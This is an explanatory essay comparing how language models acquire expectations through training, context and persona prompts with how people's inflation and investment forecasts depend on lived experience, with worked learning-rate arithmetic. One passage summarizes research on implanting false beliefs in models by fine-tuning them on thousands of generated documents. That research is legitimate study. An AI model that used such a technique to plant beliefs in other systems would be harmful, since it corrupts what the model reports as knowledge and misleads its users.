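# Do language models form expectations from training as people form them from experience?

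## What is being compared, and what counts as an expectation in a language model?

An expectation is a forecast, or a probability, about something not yet known, such as next year's inflation or the winner of an election. People form expectations partly from what they have lived through. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, also produces forecasts on request, and the text its developers trained it on is a kind of past.

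In February 2021, shortly before US inflation took off, the New York Fed's household survey asked people what inflation they expected over the coming year. The median answer was 4.0 percent among respondents over 60 and 3.0 percent among those under 40. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, attributes the gap to the high inflation of the 1970s, which the older group had lived through and the younger group had not. Stevanović concedes that the survey comparison does not control for other differences between old and young people. But the explanation is consistent with *Learning from Inflation Experiences* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2016), which found in 57 years of survey data that people give extra weight to the inflation of their own lifetimes.

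Suppose a researcher takes a trained language model, trains it further on several thousand newspaper reports about the inflation of the 1970s, and asks it to forecast next year's inflation rate. If the forecast is higher than it was before the extra training, has the same thing happened to the model as to the 65-year-old?

That question has two parts. Does training overweight some events, as a lifetime does? And do models project recent trends onward, as people do? The two can come apart. Someone who remembers the 1970s vividly may still expect inflation to fall next year, and someone with no such memories may see three rising months and predict a fourth. (Economists also have a theory called "experience-weighted attraction", which describes how players in a game come to favour strategies that pay off, and which is a different idea.)

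### Rational and adaptive expectations

Calling an event overweighted assumes that some other weight would be right. The usual standard in economics is rational expectations, which John Muth proposed in the early 1960s. A forecaster with rational expectations uses all the available information and understands the process that generates the outcomes, so the forecast equals the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Such a forecaster is still often wrong, but the errors "will not persistently occur on one side or the other", as Thomas Sargent explains in an entry for Econlib, an online economics library.

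Researchers can therefore test the standard by collecting forecasts, computing the errors, and checking whether anything the forecasters knew at the time would have predicted those errors. Survey forecasts usually fail this test. Economists disagree about what the failure means, because the people surveyed may not be the ones whose decisions matter, and surveys may measure expectations badly.

Adaptive expectations are an older and simpler rule:

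new forecast = old forecast + gain × (outcome − old forecast)

The gain is a number between 0 and 1, the share of each error by which the forecaster adjusts the forecast. Suppose someone expected 2 percent inflation, the outcome was 6 percent, and the gain is 0.25. The error is 4 points, so the forecast rises by a quarter of that, 1 point, to 3 percent. If inflation stays at 6 percent, the next forecasts are 3.75 and then about 4.3 percent. These are all too low, and a forecaster who understood that inflation had settled at 6 percent would not keep underestimating it. The adaptive rule is also the rational one for some special processes, but not in general.

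Each forecast is a weighted average of earlier outcomes, and the gain also determines how quickly the weights shrink as outcomes get older. With a gain of 0.25, the latest outcome counts for 25 percent, the one before it for about 19 percent, and the one before that for about 14 percent. An outcome ten years older than the latest counts for little more than 1 percent. A person who updated this way once a year would give almost no weight to the 1970s by 2021, so a fixed gain of that size can't describe the older respondents in the survey. In Malmendier and Nagel's version, the gain depends on the person's age.

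An average of past outcomes can't exceed the highest of them, so after inflation of 2, 4 and 6 percent, an adaptive forecaster who started within that range will not predict 8. Someone who predicts 8 is following the trend, which is correct if inflation really does rise two points every year. Extrapolation here means projecting a recent trend further than the underlying process warrants, so we can't tell whether a forecast of 8 is extrapolation without knowing what process generated the series.

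### How a model acquires its past

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which are different from the weight an economist gives to an observation. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. During training, a procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

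Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Few companies publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI documents the whole sequence for its open model family in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The models first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, much of it from the web. They then trained on 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens that taught them to handle long documents. Pretraining the larger model took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 specialised chips.

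A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about faith-based charities, internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders.

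Post-training, which covers everything after that, turns the text-continuer into something that answers questions. For Olmo 3 it took about nine days. Lambert divides it into three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with the answers it should give.
- Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers, and makes the kind that people or other models prefer more probable.
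- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them (a program can check a sum, for instance) and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Preference tuning often works through reinforcement learning as well, with a second model that has learned people's preferences doing the scoring.

Post-training uses much less data than pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.3 million supervised fine-tuning examples and about 200,000 preference pairs for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model.

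Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The imaginary model with its 1970s newspapers is an example. Researchers with modest budgets often use a form called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method trains 10,000 times fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning for the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, and that its results were as good or better on the models it compared.

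Developers arrange the stages of training by skill. The later stages of Olmo 3, for example, lean towards mathematics, code and reasoning. A document's place in that order is a poor guide to when the events in it happened. The comparison with people is tempting partly because the stages follow one another as the periods of a life do.

### Weights, context and persona

The inflation of the 1970s can affect a model's forecast because training left a trace of it in the weights, or because somebody mentions it in the context, the text that the model works from when it is in use. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) treats these as two channels for the same data. The model either predicts with the data in its context and its weights unchanged, or is fine-tuned on the data and then predicts without it in the context.

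Models use information differently depending on whether they were trained on it or given it in the context. In the controlled experiments of *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), models were on average better at drawing further conclusions from new information when it was in the context than when they had been fine-tuned on it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared how models treat a false claim learned in training with how they treat one given in the prompt. To train a model on a claim, they used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which means fine-tuning on many generated documents (here 10,000 per claim) that all treat the claim as true. Models trained this way tended to use the claim as ordinary knowledge. A model without this training often went along with a claim in its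 prompt, but almost always said where it came from. On simple questions, only 9 percent of its answers relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt. This looks like the difference in people between knowing something and having just been told it, though whether either resembles having lived through it is harder to say.

The third way to influence a model's expectations is a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person of a certain age, job or history. The prompt is also text in the context, but it need not contain any facts about inflation. The model fills in how such a person would talk.

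One prompt can combine all three. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo answer the Bank of England's household survey for early 2023, near the peak of British inflation. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have learned about the surge in training. The prompt assigned a persona (in their example, a man aged 16 to 24 in the north of England or Northern Ireland who rents his home) and then gave recent price increases of 17 percent for food and about 88 percent for energy. A high answer could result from the figures, the persona, or something the model learned before the surge about how households react to food prices. Anesti and colleagues could separate the first two by varying the prompt. Isolating the effect of the weights is much harder, because it would require a model with a different training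 history.

The persona is the easiest of the three to mistake for experience. Stevanović also asked two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, to forecast US inflation for 2021 in the role of an economist who had started work in either the early 1970s or the mid-2000s. With the data available in January 2021, the average forecast was 3.87 percent for the older economist and 2.42 percent for the younger, a gap about as large as the one between old and young in the household survey. But each model used the same weights, and so had the same training history, in both roles. The result shows that the models can reproduce how experience is supposed to affect a forecast, but it doesn't show that their own training had such an effect.

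Another difficulty is look-ahead bias, the error of crediting a model with foresight about events its training data already described. Both models had training data from well after 2021. Stevanović therefore relies only on the gap between the personas, assuming that hindsight shifts both forecasts equally. That assumption could fail because the older economist's prompt mentions the oil embargo and stagflation, as does much later commentary on 2021, so hindsight could shift that persona's forecast more. Stevanović replies that the gap shrank to 0.38 points with the October data, which a constant effect of hindsight would not explain. This is a partial answer at best, because nine of the year's twelve monthly figures were already in the prompt by October, leaving the two annual forecasts little room to differ.

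### Four ways to measure an expectation

The most direct way to measure a model's expectation is to ask for a number, though even this requires some decisions. Anesti and colleagues offered the survey's bands, such as "risen by 13-14%", and converted each answer to the middle of its band. They recorded any answer above 15 percent as 15.5, so a model that expected 30 percent inflation would have looked the same as one that expected 16.

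A researcher can also read the token probabilities behind an answer instead of the answer itself. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) illustrate the benefit with a choice between two brands of nappies. A price cut that moves the probability of one brand from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the model's most probable answer, while a much larger move, from 0.01 to 0.49, does not. They prove that, under unbiased sampling, the average of these probabilities over many runs equals the share of runs that produce each option. In their experiment, reading the probabilities took up to 20 times less computation than asking repeatedly. However, the probability of an answer can differ from the probability the model assigns to the event. A model might assign a 60 percent probability to inflation above 5 percent, yet output "yes" in 99 runs out of 100 when asked whether inflation will exceed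 5 percent.

Choices are a third source. A researcher can offer the model a bet that wins two points if inflation exceeds 5 percent and loses one point otherwise. Anyone who cares only about the average result should take the bet when the probability is above one third. If the researcher changes the odds step by step, the point at which the model switches from accepting to refusing reveals a probability that it never stated. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) infers beliefs from such switch points.

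Finally, an expectation may appear only as an assumption implicit in a model's predictions. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests for such an assumption without asking models for the date. It gives them openings such as "In 1960 there", varying the year, and compares how likely different verbs are to come next. While "was" and "were" are more likely, the model is taken to be treating the year as past. The first year for which "is", "are" or "will" become more likely counts as the model's implicit present.

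These measures can disagree. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found that models' decisions in diagnosis tasks carried information missing from their stated probabilities, though not much for the strongest models. Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on the method of comparison even when the answers are identical.

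So the term "model belief" is best reserved for what a model consistently treats as true or likely across different ways of asking, with no claim about consciousness. (Sun and Zhang use the phrase for token probabilities alone.) In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models have beliefs in this sense. They asked a range of models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then checked whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For highly capable models, it ranked the remaining answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse, and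 often required a higher probability before acting when the same decision was framed as a bet. Some of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from small models, including Sutradhar and Roger's main one, which has 8 billion parameters. With a model of that size, a change in the stated forecast is a poor guide to what the model will do when the question takes another form.

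## How do personal experience and recent trends shape human expectations?

Economists have measured how personal experience and recent trends affect people's expectations, mostly with surveys, and the effects of experience last much longer. A bad decade can still influence someone's forecasts many years later, while most of the optimism that investors gain from a good quarter on the stock market fades within a year.

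### Stock returns over a lifetime

According to an old story, Americans who grew up in the Great Depression never trusted the stock market again. Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, tested this with data from 1960 to 2007 from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which asks US households about their savings and investments. They checked whether an average of the stock returns over a person's life so far predicted that person's attitudes and investments, holding constant age, survey year and household characteristics. People who had lived through low returns were more pessimistic about future returns, less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. If they did own shares, they put less of their savings into them.

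The average is a weighted one, and the weights follow a simple rule:

weight on the return k years ago is proportional to (age − k)^λ

If λ is 0, every year of a person's life gets equal weight. A positive λ gives recent years more weight, and a negative λ gives early years more, as we would expect if childhood impressions dominated. Years before birth get no weight. Malmendier and Nagel estimated λ from the data along with the model's other parameters. *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise* (Malmendier, 2021), a review of this research, reports estimates from 1.1 to 1.9, so recent years count for more than childhood.

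If λ = 1.5, last year's return gets a weight proportional to 49^1.5, which is 343, for a person aged 50. The return from the year the person turned ten gets a weight proportional to 10^1.5, about 32. The distant year still counts, but the recent one counts about eleven times as much. The table gives the share of the total weight that falls on the last ten years.

| Age | Equal weights (λ = 0) | λ = 1.5 |
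| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 34% | 64% |
| 50 | 20% | 43% |
| 70 | 14% | 32% |

A crash within the last decade therefore counts about twice as much for the 30-year-old as for the 70-year-old. Most of that difference would exist even if every year were weighted equally, because ten years is a larger share of the younger person's life.

The effects are large enough to matter. Malmendier reports the figure for bonds: moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of experienced bond returns raised the probability of owning bonds by about 11 percentage points, when the average was about 38 percent. (Bond returns went with bond holdings and stock returns with stock holdings, with no significant effect from one to the other.)

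Economists call it an experience effect when people who lived through events give them more weight than people who know the same facts only from records. Someone who bought no shares in 1950 because the Depression had left them poor would not be an example, so the studies control for income and wealth where they can.

### Inflation over a lifetime

The decision to own shares can reflect much besides a forecast. Since 1953, the Michigan Survey of Consumers has asked US households directly what inflation they expect. For their 2016 inflation study, Malmendier and Nagel combined these answers with a price index that starts 74 years earlier, early enough to cover the lives of the oldest respondents.

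In their model each person tries to learn how next quarter's inflation depends on this quarter's. That means learning both a long-run level and how slowly inflation returns to it. The person corrects the estimates after each surprise, as in the adaptive rule, but with a gain that shrinks with age:

gain = θ ÷ number of quarters lived so far

The gain is capped at 1, a limit that applies only in the first few quarters of life. If θ is 1, the person weights all the quarters of their life equally, because the hundredth observation should move a plain average by one hundredth of the surprise. A larger θ gives more weight to recent quarters. Malmendier reports an estimate of 3.044.

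With that value, the gain is about 2.5 percent at age 30 and 1.3 percent at age 60. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose people learn only the level of inflation. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old both expect 2 percent inflation, then see 8 percent for four quarters in a row. The 30-year-old's estimate rises by about 0.6 percentage points and the 60-year-old's by about 0.3. The younger person reacts more because they have less past experience to weigh against the new data, so the rule needs no separate assumption that young people are more reactive.

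The two weighting rules are nearly equivalent. A gain that shrinks with age produces weights that follow the earlier formula, with λ roughly equal to θ − 1. The inflation estimate therefore corresponds to a λ of about 2, which means the weights decline a little more steeply than in the estimates for stocks. Malmendier finds the similarity remarkable, given that the two studies use different surveys and one explains investments while the other explains stated forecasts.

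When the model predicts a one-point difference between two people's forecasts based on their histories, their stated forecasts differ by 0.67 points on average. The clearest case is the late 1970s and early 1980s, when people under 40 expected much higher inflation than people over 60, by almost 3 points at the peak. Younger people had known little except high inflation, while older people also remembered decades of fairly stable prices.

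The same arithmetic casts some doubt on Stevanović's view that the 1970s explain the one-point gap between old and young in the 2021 survey. For someone aged 65 in 2021, a θ of 3.044 gives the years from 1970 to 1982 only about 6 percent of the total weight. If inflation in those years was 5 points higher than in the rest of that person's life, the weighted average rises by 0.3 points. With the estimate of 0.67, the stated forecast then rises by only about 0.2 points. This calculation is rough because people in the full model also learn how persistent inflation is. Still, it leaves most of the one-point gap unexplained. The 1970s may weigh more than the rule implies, or older respondents may differ from younger ones in ways unrelated to the 1970s.

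Everyday shopping also shapes expectations. In a study Malmendier describes, D'Acunto and colleagues matched the recorded purchases of US households to surveys of the same households in 2015 and 2016. They sorted households into eight groups by how much the prices of their own shopping had risen. The top group expected inflation half a percentage point higher than the bottom group did, when actual inflation was around 1 percent. The prices of frequently bought goods had the most influence. The link with expectations was 20 to 50 percent stronger when the researchers weighted price changes by purchase frequency than when they weighted them by money spent, and only the frequency-weighted measure mattered when both were in the same regression. A household that buys milk twice a week and a washing machine once a decade seems to learn about inflation mainly from the milk. Large price changes also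 counted for more than small ones.

### Projecting the recent trend

The evidence that people chase trends comes mainly from investors. *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) uses six surveys that together cover 1963 to 2011. Respondents ranged from ordinary households to the chief financial officers of large companies, and one series classifies investment newsletters as optimistic or pessimistic. The surveys mostly rise and fall together, which would be unlikely if people were answering at random.

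Investors expected high returns after the market had done well. In the Gallup survey, a 20 percent rise in the market over the past year was associated with an expected return about 1.8 percentage points higher for the next year. Greenwood and Shleifer converted Gallup's optimism scores into percentage returns. On that scale, expectations peaked at 14.3 percent in January 2000, shortly before the dot-com crash, and were lowest, at 3.9 percent, in February 2009, shortly before the recovery. Earnings growth and unemployment explained little once the regression included past returns and the level of stock prices.

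In the Gallup data, when investors' expected return was one percentage point higher, the actual return over the next twelve months was about two points lower on average. If their forecasts were rational, it would have been one point higher. The estimate is noisy, and the data can't rule out that there is no relation, but they do reject the one-for-one relation that rationality requires. The negative relation is stronger over three years. Similarly, *From the Horse's Mouth* (Amromin and Sharpe, 2012) found that the variables that predict high stock returns were associated with low expectations among household investors.

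Some economists distrust such surveys, partly because people who say "high returns" may mean that companies will earn a lot, or may adjust their answers for risk without saying so. Greenwood and Shleifer reply that the questions are explicitly about stock returns, and that a fully risk-adjusted answer would be the interest rate on safe assets. But the chief financial officers' forecasts averaged about 6 percent in the 2000s, well above the Treasury bill rate. Respondents also seem to have meant what they said, since money flowed into equity funds when they were optimistic.

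Market-wide movements coincide with other changes in the economy, so evidence from individual stocks is useful. In *Extrapolative Beliefs in the Cross-Section*, Da, Huang and Jin (2021) used data from an online platform where people ranked stocks by how well they expected them to do over the next week. People ranked stocks higher when their recent returns were higher, and gave the most weight to the latest returns. Stocks that the crowd ranked highly tended to do worse in the following week.

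Even here nobody knows the process that generates the returns, so the case for calling the forecasts extrapolation depends on the fact that they turned out badly. Researchers can avoid this problem in a laboratory by programming the process themselves. In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) did this, showing participants a series of numbers and asking them to predict later values. Each value kept a fixed fraction of the previous value's distance from the average, plus a random amount. The researchers varied that fraction, called the persistence, between participants.

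Afrouzi and colleagues found that participants leaned too heavily on the latest value when making forecasts, especially when shocks were short-lived. Suppose the latest number is 10 above average. If the persistence is 0.9, the right forecast is 9 above average, and someone who predicts 10 has overreacted by only 1. If the persistence is 0.2, the right forecast is 2 above average, and someone who predicts 6 has overreacted by 4. Participants adjusted somewhat to the kind of process they were watching, but not nearly enough, and they overreacted more in forecasts further ahead. Afrouzi and colleagues propose that recalling older information takes effort, so people rely too much on the latest figure when judging what is normal.

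This effect is hard to equate with a lifetime experience effect because it fades much faster. On average across their surveys, Greenwood and Shleifer estimate that each quarter's stock return gets 0.56 times the weight of the next quarter's, so a return from four quarters earlier gets about a tenth of the weight of the latest one. (They also call this decay rate λ, but it is unrelated to the λ in *Depression Babies*.) Under the lifetime rule with λ = 1.5, a 50-year-old gives the year before last 97 percent of the weight of last year.

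Both estimates can be right because they measure different things. Greenwood and Shleifer follow the average investor through time. The lifetime studies compare people at the same date, which removes whatever affects everyone equally. If a good quarter makes all investors equally more optimistic, the change shows up strongly in the first analysis and not at all in the second. A person's expectations can combine a slow-changing view formed by their own past with a mood that changes with the market.

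### Age, period and birth year

People who were 65 in 2021 were born around 1956. Their forecasts might differ from those of 30-year-olds because of their age, because of something about people born in the 1950s (such as their schooling), or because they remember the 1970s. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Combining surveys from different years helps only partly, because age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so one of the three can't change while the other two stay fixed.

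Malmendier and Nagel use the rises and falls of inflation over time to separate the effect of experience from those of age and fixed generational traits. They first remove the effects of everything that respondents to a given survey share, such as the news and professional forecasts. If ageing by itself made people expect more inflation, older people would always expect more than younger people. In the Michigan data they expect more in some periods and less in others, and the experience model reproduces these slow reversals. A fixed trait of people born in the 1950s can't explain the reversals either, because its effect would stay the same over time.

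The method relies on the gap between generations' experienced returns changing over time. For bonds, this gap hardly changed after the mid-1980s, when inflation had fallen and young people always had better experienced returns than their elders. A nearly constant gap looks just like a fixed difference between people born at different times. The bond results are accordingly weaker when Malmendier and Nagel restrict the data to those years or allow for such fixed differences.

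Malmendier and Steiny found a second source of evidence in immigrants to the United States, who face the same housing market but have lived through different histories of inflation. Those from high-inflation countries were more likely to own their homes, which fits the common view of a house as protection against inflation. But they might also differ in other ways, such as a preference for owning property that has nothing to do with inflation. The grocery data partly address this problem because D'Acunto and colleagues followed the same households across surveys. When the prices a household paid rose faster, it expected more inflation. They also found that women expected higher inflation than men in the same household, and that the difference disappeared once they accounted for who did most of the grocery shopping.

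These comparisons are all observational, since no one assigned people their past experiences. But the comparisons by age, birth year and country of origin would each need a different bias to produce the same pattern, which I think is unlikely.

### Is it a mistake to discount the past?

Recent data often deserve more weight, so favoring them is not in itself evidence of an error. If a central bank adopts an inflation target and sticks to it, inflation figures from before the change describe a different process, and a forecaster can sensibly ignore them. More generally, a constant gain suits a quantity whose average drifts over time. In an early version of their inflation study, Malmendier and Nagel point out that expectations averaged over all ages look much like the result of learning with a constant gain.

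This defence can't easily explain why the weights depend on a person's date of birth. In 2021, the inflation of 1975 was equally long ago for everybody, and anyone could look it up. If the world has changed since then, it has changed for the 65-year-old as well.

The best evidence that experience shapes even well-informed people's expectations comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the body that sets US interest rates, whose members have staff economists to give them all the history they want. This evidence counts against a possible defense of rational expectations, that the 30-year-old is merely badly informed because looking up history takes more effort than remembering one's own life. Malmendier and colleagues compared each member's inflation forecast with the one that the member's lifetime would imply, after subtracting the staff's forecast from both. Experience accounted for about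 35 percent of the variation in an extended sample from 1992 to 2007. That figure is probably too high, because subtracting the same number from both sides creates some correlation by itself. But the relation holds up with controls for the date, which remove the staff forecast from the comparison.

Members' experience of inflation also affected their votes. At a given meeting, members whose experience implied higher inflation than their colleagues' were more likely to dissent in favour of higher interest rates. Henry Wallich, a governor of the Federal Reserve from 1975 to 1986, was an extreme case. He grew up in Berlin during the hyperinflation of 1923 and dissented 27 times, which is still the record. He was such an outlier that the researchers had to use a separate variable for the hyperinflation.

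Romer and Romer had earlier found that when committee members depart from the staff forecast, they tend to make it worse. So the members' experience doesn't seem to give them useful knowledge that the staff lacked. Relying on experience can also cost households money. Borrowers who have lived through high inflation tend to prefer fixed-rate mortgages because they expect interest rates to rise. Botsch and Malmendier estimated that households that would have chosen an adjustable rate if not for this experience paid an extra $8,000 to $16,000 over the time they expected to stay in the house.

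Much of this evidence, though, depends on the inflation of the 1970s. The estimates for committee members depend largely on whether they lived through it and at what age, and it also produced the widest gap in the household data. We have few independent cases of such inflation in a rich country, so the exact shape of the weights is less certain than a value such as 3.044 suggests.

Extrapolation is harder to defend as a reasonable response to change. In Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment, the process stayed the same throughout, so older observations were as informative about it as new ones. Participants might still have suspected a change, out of a habit that works well enough outside the laboratory. Their extrapolation would still be an error, but the habit would explain it.

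### Beliefs or preferences

Someone who avoids shares after a crash may expect low returns, or may expect the same returns as everyone else but have become less willing to take risks. Only the first explanation is about expectations, and investment data alone can't show which is correct.

Malmendier (2021), in *Experience Effects in Finance*, gives several answers to the question of whether experience changes people's beliefs or their preferences. The more useful one here is that nearly all of the studies also ask people what they expect. *Depression Babies* found pessimism about future returns as well as a lower willingness to take risks, so both beliefs and preferences probably change. Malmendier accepts that the evidence on beliefs doesn't rule out a change in preferences. Malmendier also argues that the distinction matters less than economists suppose, because in standard theory different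 combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to the same choices, but this is little help in learning about beliefs in particular.

Malmendier and Shen found that people who had lived through more unemployment were more pessimistic about their future finances and spent less than others with similar income, wealth and job status. But with the same controls, past unemployment did not predict later income, so their pessimism was mistaken on average. Because they spent less, they built up more savings.

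Malmendier and Nagel's inflation paper is stronger evidence about expectations than their other paper. It uses forecasts of something people do not choose, and its findings do not depend on a theory of how people feel about risk.

### What experience may do to the brain

Malmendier looks to the way brains store what they learn to explain why living through an event differs from knowing about it. Nerve cells communicate across junctions called synapses. When one cell repeatedly stimulates another, the receiving cell gains receptors, so a weaker signal can set it off later. Bliss and Lømo first described this strengthening in 1973, and neuroscientists now treat it as their main cellular model of how memories form. Connections that go unused weaken and may disappear. Frey and Morris later suggested that earlier activity can leave a chemical tag at a synapse, which makes some of these changes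 last much longer.

These mechanisms parallel the survey findings. Strengthened connections would make past experience last, and new experience would explain why recent years count for more. Repetition matters for synapses, as it does in the findings on grocery prices. Strong emotion also helps to fix a memory, partly through the amygdala, and losing one's savings is more upsetting than reading about somebody else who did. Experts have the same kind of brain as everyone else, so their knowledge would not protect them from these effects. Malmendier's *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise* uses a computer analogy to argue that economists usually blame bad forecasts on poor information or faulty software, when experience has changed the hardware itself.

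Malmendier rightly calls the step from molecules to human choices "necessarily daring". There is good evidence that synapses change with use and that forecasts vary with personal history, but no study has traced an inflation forecast to a change in anyone's synapses. Reading also changes the brain, and a student remembers the history of the 1970s through the same sort of process. Plasticity alone therefore doesn't explain why living through those years should affect forecasts more than reading about them. The explanation has to be differences in emotion and repetition, but the surveys barely measure emotion.

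The economic studies have not so far found that bad experiences affect people more than good ones. Good stock returns encourage people to invest about as much as bad ones discourage them. The emotional part of the explanation would suggest otherwise, since much of the neuroscience that Malmendier cites concerns stress and trauma.

A less ambitious explanation is what psychologists call availability: people judge an event to be likely when examples come easily to mind, as events from their own lives do. Malmendier agrees that this fits the evidence and leads to similar predictions, but hopes that studying the brain will show which experiences stick and what brings them back. Some economists have begun to model recall directly, with theories in which present circumstances cue memories of similar past episodes. In such a theory, the 65-year-old's memory of the 1970s matters most when something,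 such as a jump in the price of petrol, calls it up, so their forecast is not permanently higher.

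## Does training weight its examples as a lifetime weights events?

In Malmendier and Nagel's account, people correct their estimate of inflation after every surprise, but by a smaller fraction of the surprise as they get older. Training also corrects a model after every error. The match is exact for a learner with a single adjustable number, and experiments show how closely it holds for real models with billions of parameters.

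### A learner with one number

Call the number m, and let it be the learner's forecast of inflation. Each training example is an inflation rate x. The training procedure measures the error as ½(x − m)², half the squared difference between the two. It then applies gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, which moves m in the direction that lowers the error, by an amount proportional to the slope of the error. The slope is −(x − m), so each step is

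m ← m + η(x − m)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses. The formula is the adaptive-expectations rule, with the learning rate as the gain.

Each step multiplies the existing forecast m by 1 − η and adds the new example with weight η. An example from j steps back therefore has weight η(1 − η)^j. After n steps, the learner's initial forecast has weight (1 − η)^n.

Suppose the learner finishes its main training with a forecast of 2 percent, and a developer then fine-tunes it with η = 0.01 on examples that all give 8 percent. After 50 examples, the old forecast has a weight of 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so the new forecast is 8 − 6 × 0.605, or about 4.4 percent. After 200 examples, the old forecast's weight is about 0.134 and the new forecast is about 7.2 percent.

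However long the main training was, 200 new examples replace 87 percent of the original 2 percent expectation, whether it came from a thousand examples or a trillion. Under the human rule, a longer past slows learning. Suppose a 50-year-old with the estimated θ of 3.044 expects 2 percent inflation and then lives through a constant 8 percent. If people learn only the level of inflation, this person needs about 9 years to forecast 4.4 percent and about 47 years to forecast 7.2 percent. In training, a developer can speed up learning by setting η to 0.1, which reduces the 200 examples needed to 19.

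### A learning rate that falls to zero

Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it, because large steps at the end would make the model depend too heavily on whichever examples came last. A common schedule ends at 10 percent of the peak. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) compared schedules across hundreds of models and found that lowering the rate linearly to zero gave better results, as long as the peak was well chosen and the model had enough data for its size.

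With such a schedule, the last examples are no longer the ones that count most. An example's final weight is the learning rate at its own step, multiplied by (1 − η) for each later step at whatever rate then applies. Early examples lose weight because many steps follow them. The last ones never gain much, because the rate is close to zero when they arrive. If the rate falls in a straight line from η₀ to zero over T steps, an example that arrives when a fraction r of the training remains has a weight roughly proportional to

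r × exp(−η₀T r² / 2)

An example's weight is largest when r, the fraction of training remaining, equals 1/√(η₀T), where η₀ is the starting learning rate and T is the number of steps. If η₀T is 25, r is 0.2, so the example with the most weight comes four-fifths of the way through training.

The table gives the share of the total weight that falls on each part of a training run or a life. Both training columns assume that the starting rate multiplied by the number of steps is 25, and the last column uses the human estimate for stock returns.

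| Part of the run or life | Constant rate | Rate falling to zero | Human rule (λ = 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half | under 0.1% | 4% | 18% |
| 50–60% | under 0.1% | 9% | 10% |
| 60–70% | under 0.1% | 19% | 13% |
| 70–80% | 1% | 28% | 16% |
| 80–90% | 8% | 28% | 20% |
| Last tenth | 92% | 12% | 23% |

Under the human rule, the most recent year always gets the most weight, though never by much. A person's gain also falls with age, but only in inverse proportion to it, so it never reaches zero.

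A model could in principle weight its training examples as a lifetime weights events. Bergsma and colleagues point out that every set of positive weights that add up to one has a learning-rate schedule that produces it, and a learning rate that fell in inverse proportion to the step number would produce the lifetime rule. But developers choose their schedules mainly to make the model predict text well.

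Once the learning rate reaches zero, new errors no longer change the model, so fine-tuning has to raise the rate again. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026), for example, fine-tuning has its own learning-rate schedule, as is usual for openly released models. The first fine-tuning examples therefore have far more effect than the last pretraining examples had. The human rule has no such restart, in which a 65-year-old's gain would return to that of a 20-year-old.

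Kotha and Liang also measured how much the learning-rate schedule changes the effect of late data. They trained small models on about 4 billion tokens, mostly ordinary web text, with a small amount of mathematics at the end. In one version the learning rate declined throughout training, and in the other it stayed high until the last tenth. With the slow decline, they would have needed about 28 times as much mathematics to match the other version's result. The effect is in the same direction but smaller in the one-number learner, where the change of schedule multiplies the weight of the final 1 percent of examples by about ten.

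### From one number to billions

Most developers of language models use a refinement of gradient descent called AdamW. It adjusts the size of each step using running averages of recent slopes. It also shrinks all the model's weights slightly at every step, which is known as weight decay. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, showed that the model's weights are then a moving average of all the updates so far:

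new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × rescaled update

The gain α is the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, and the average covers roughly the last 1/α steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a typical weight decay of 0.1, that is 10,000 steps.

AdamW, however, averages updates, and an update, unlike an observation of 8 percent inflation, depends on what the model has already learned. The same newspaper article produces a larger update in a model that predicts it badly than in one that predicts it well. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge that the moving average leaves out this dependence, but defend it as a useful simplification that helps predict experimental results.

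Old examples fade in the one-number learner because later examples move m towards their own values. In AdamW's moving average, they fade because weight decay shrinks the old updates, whatever the later examples are about. Real training involves both processes.

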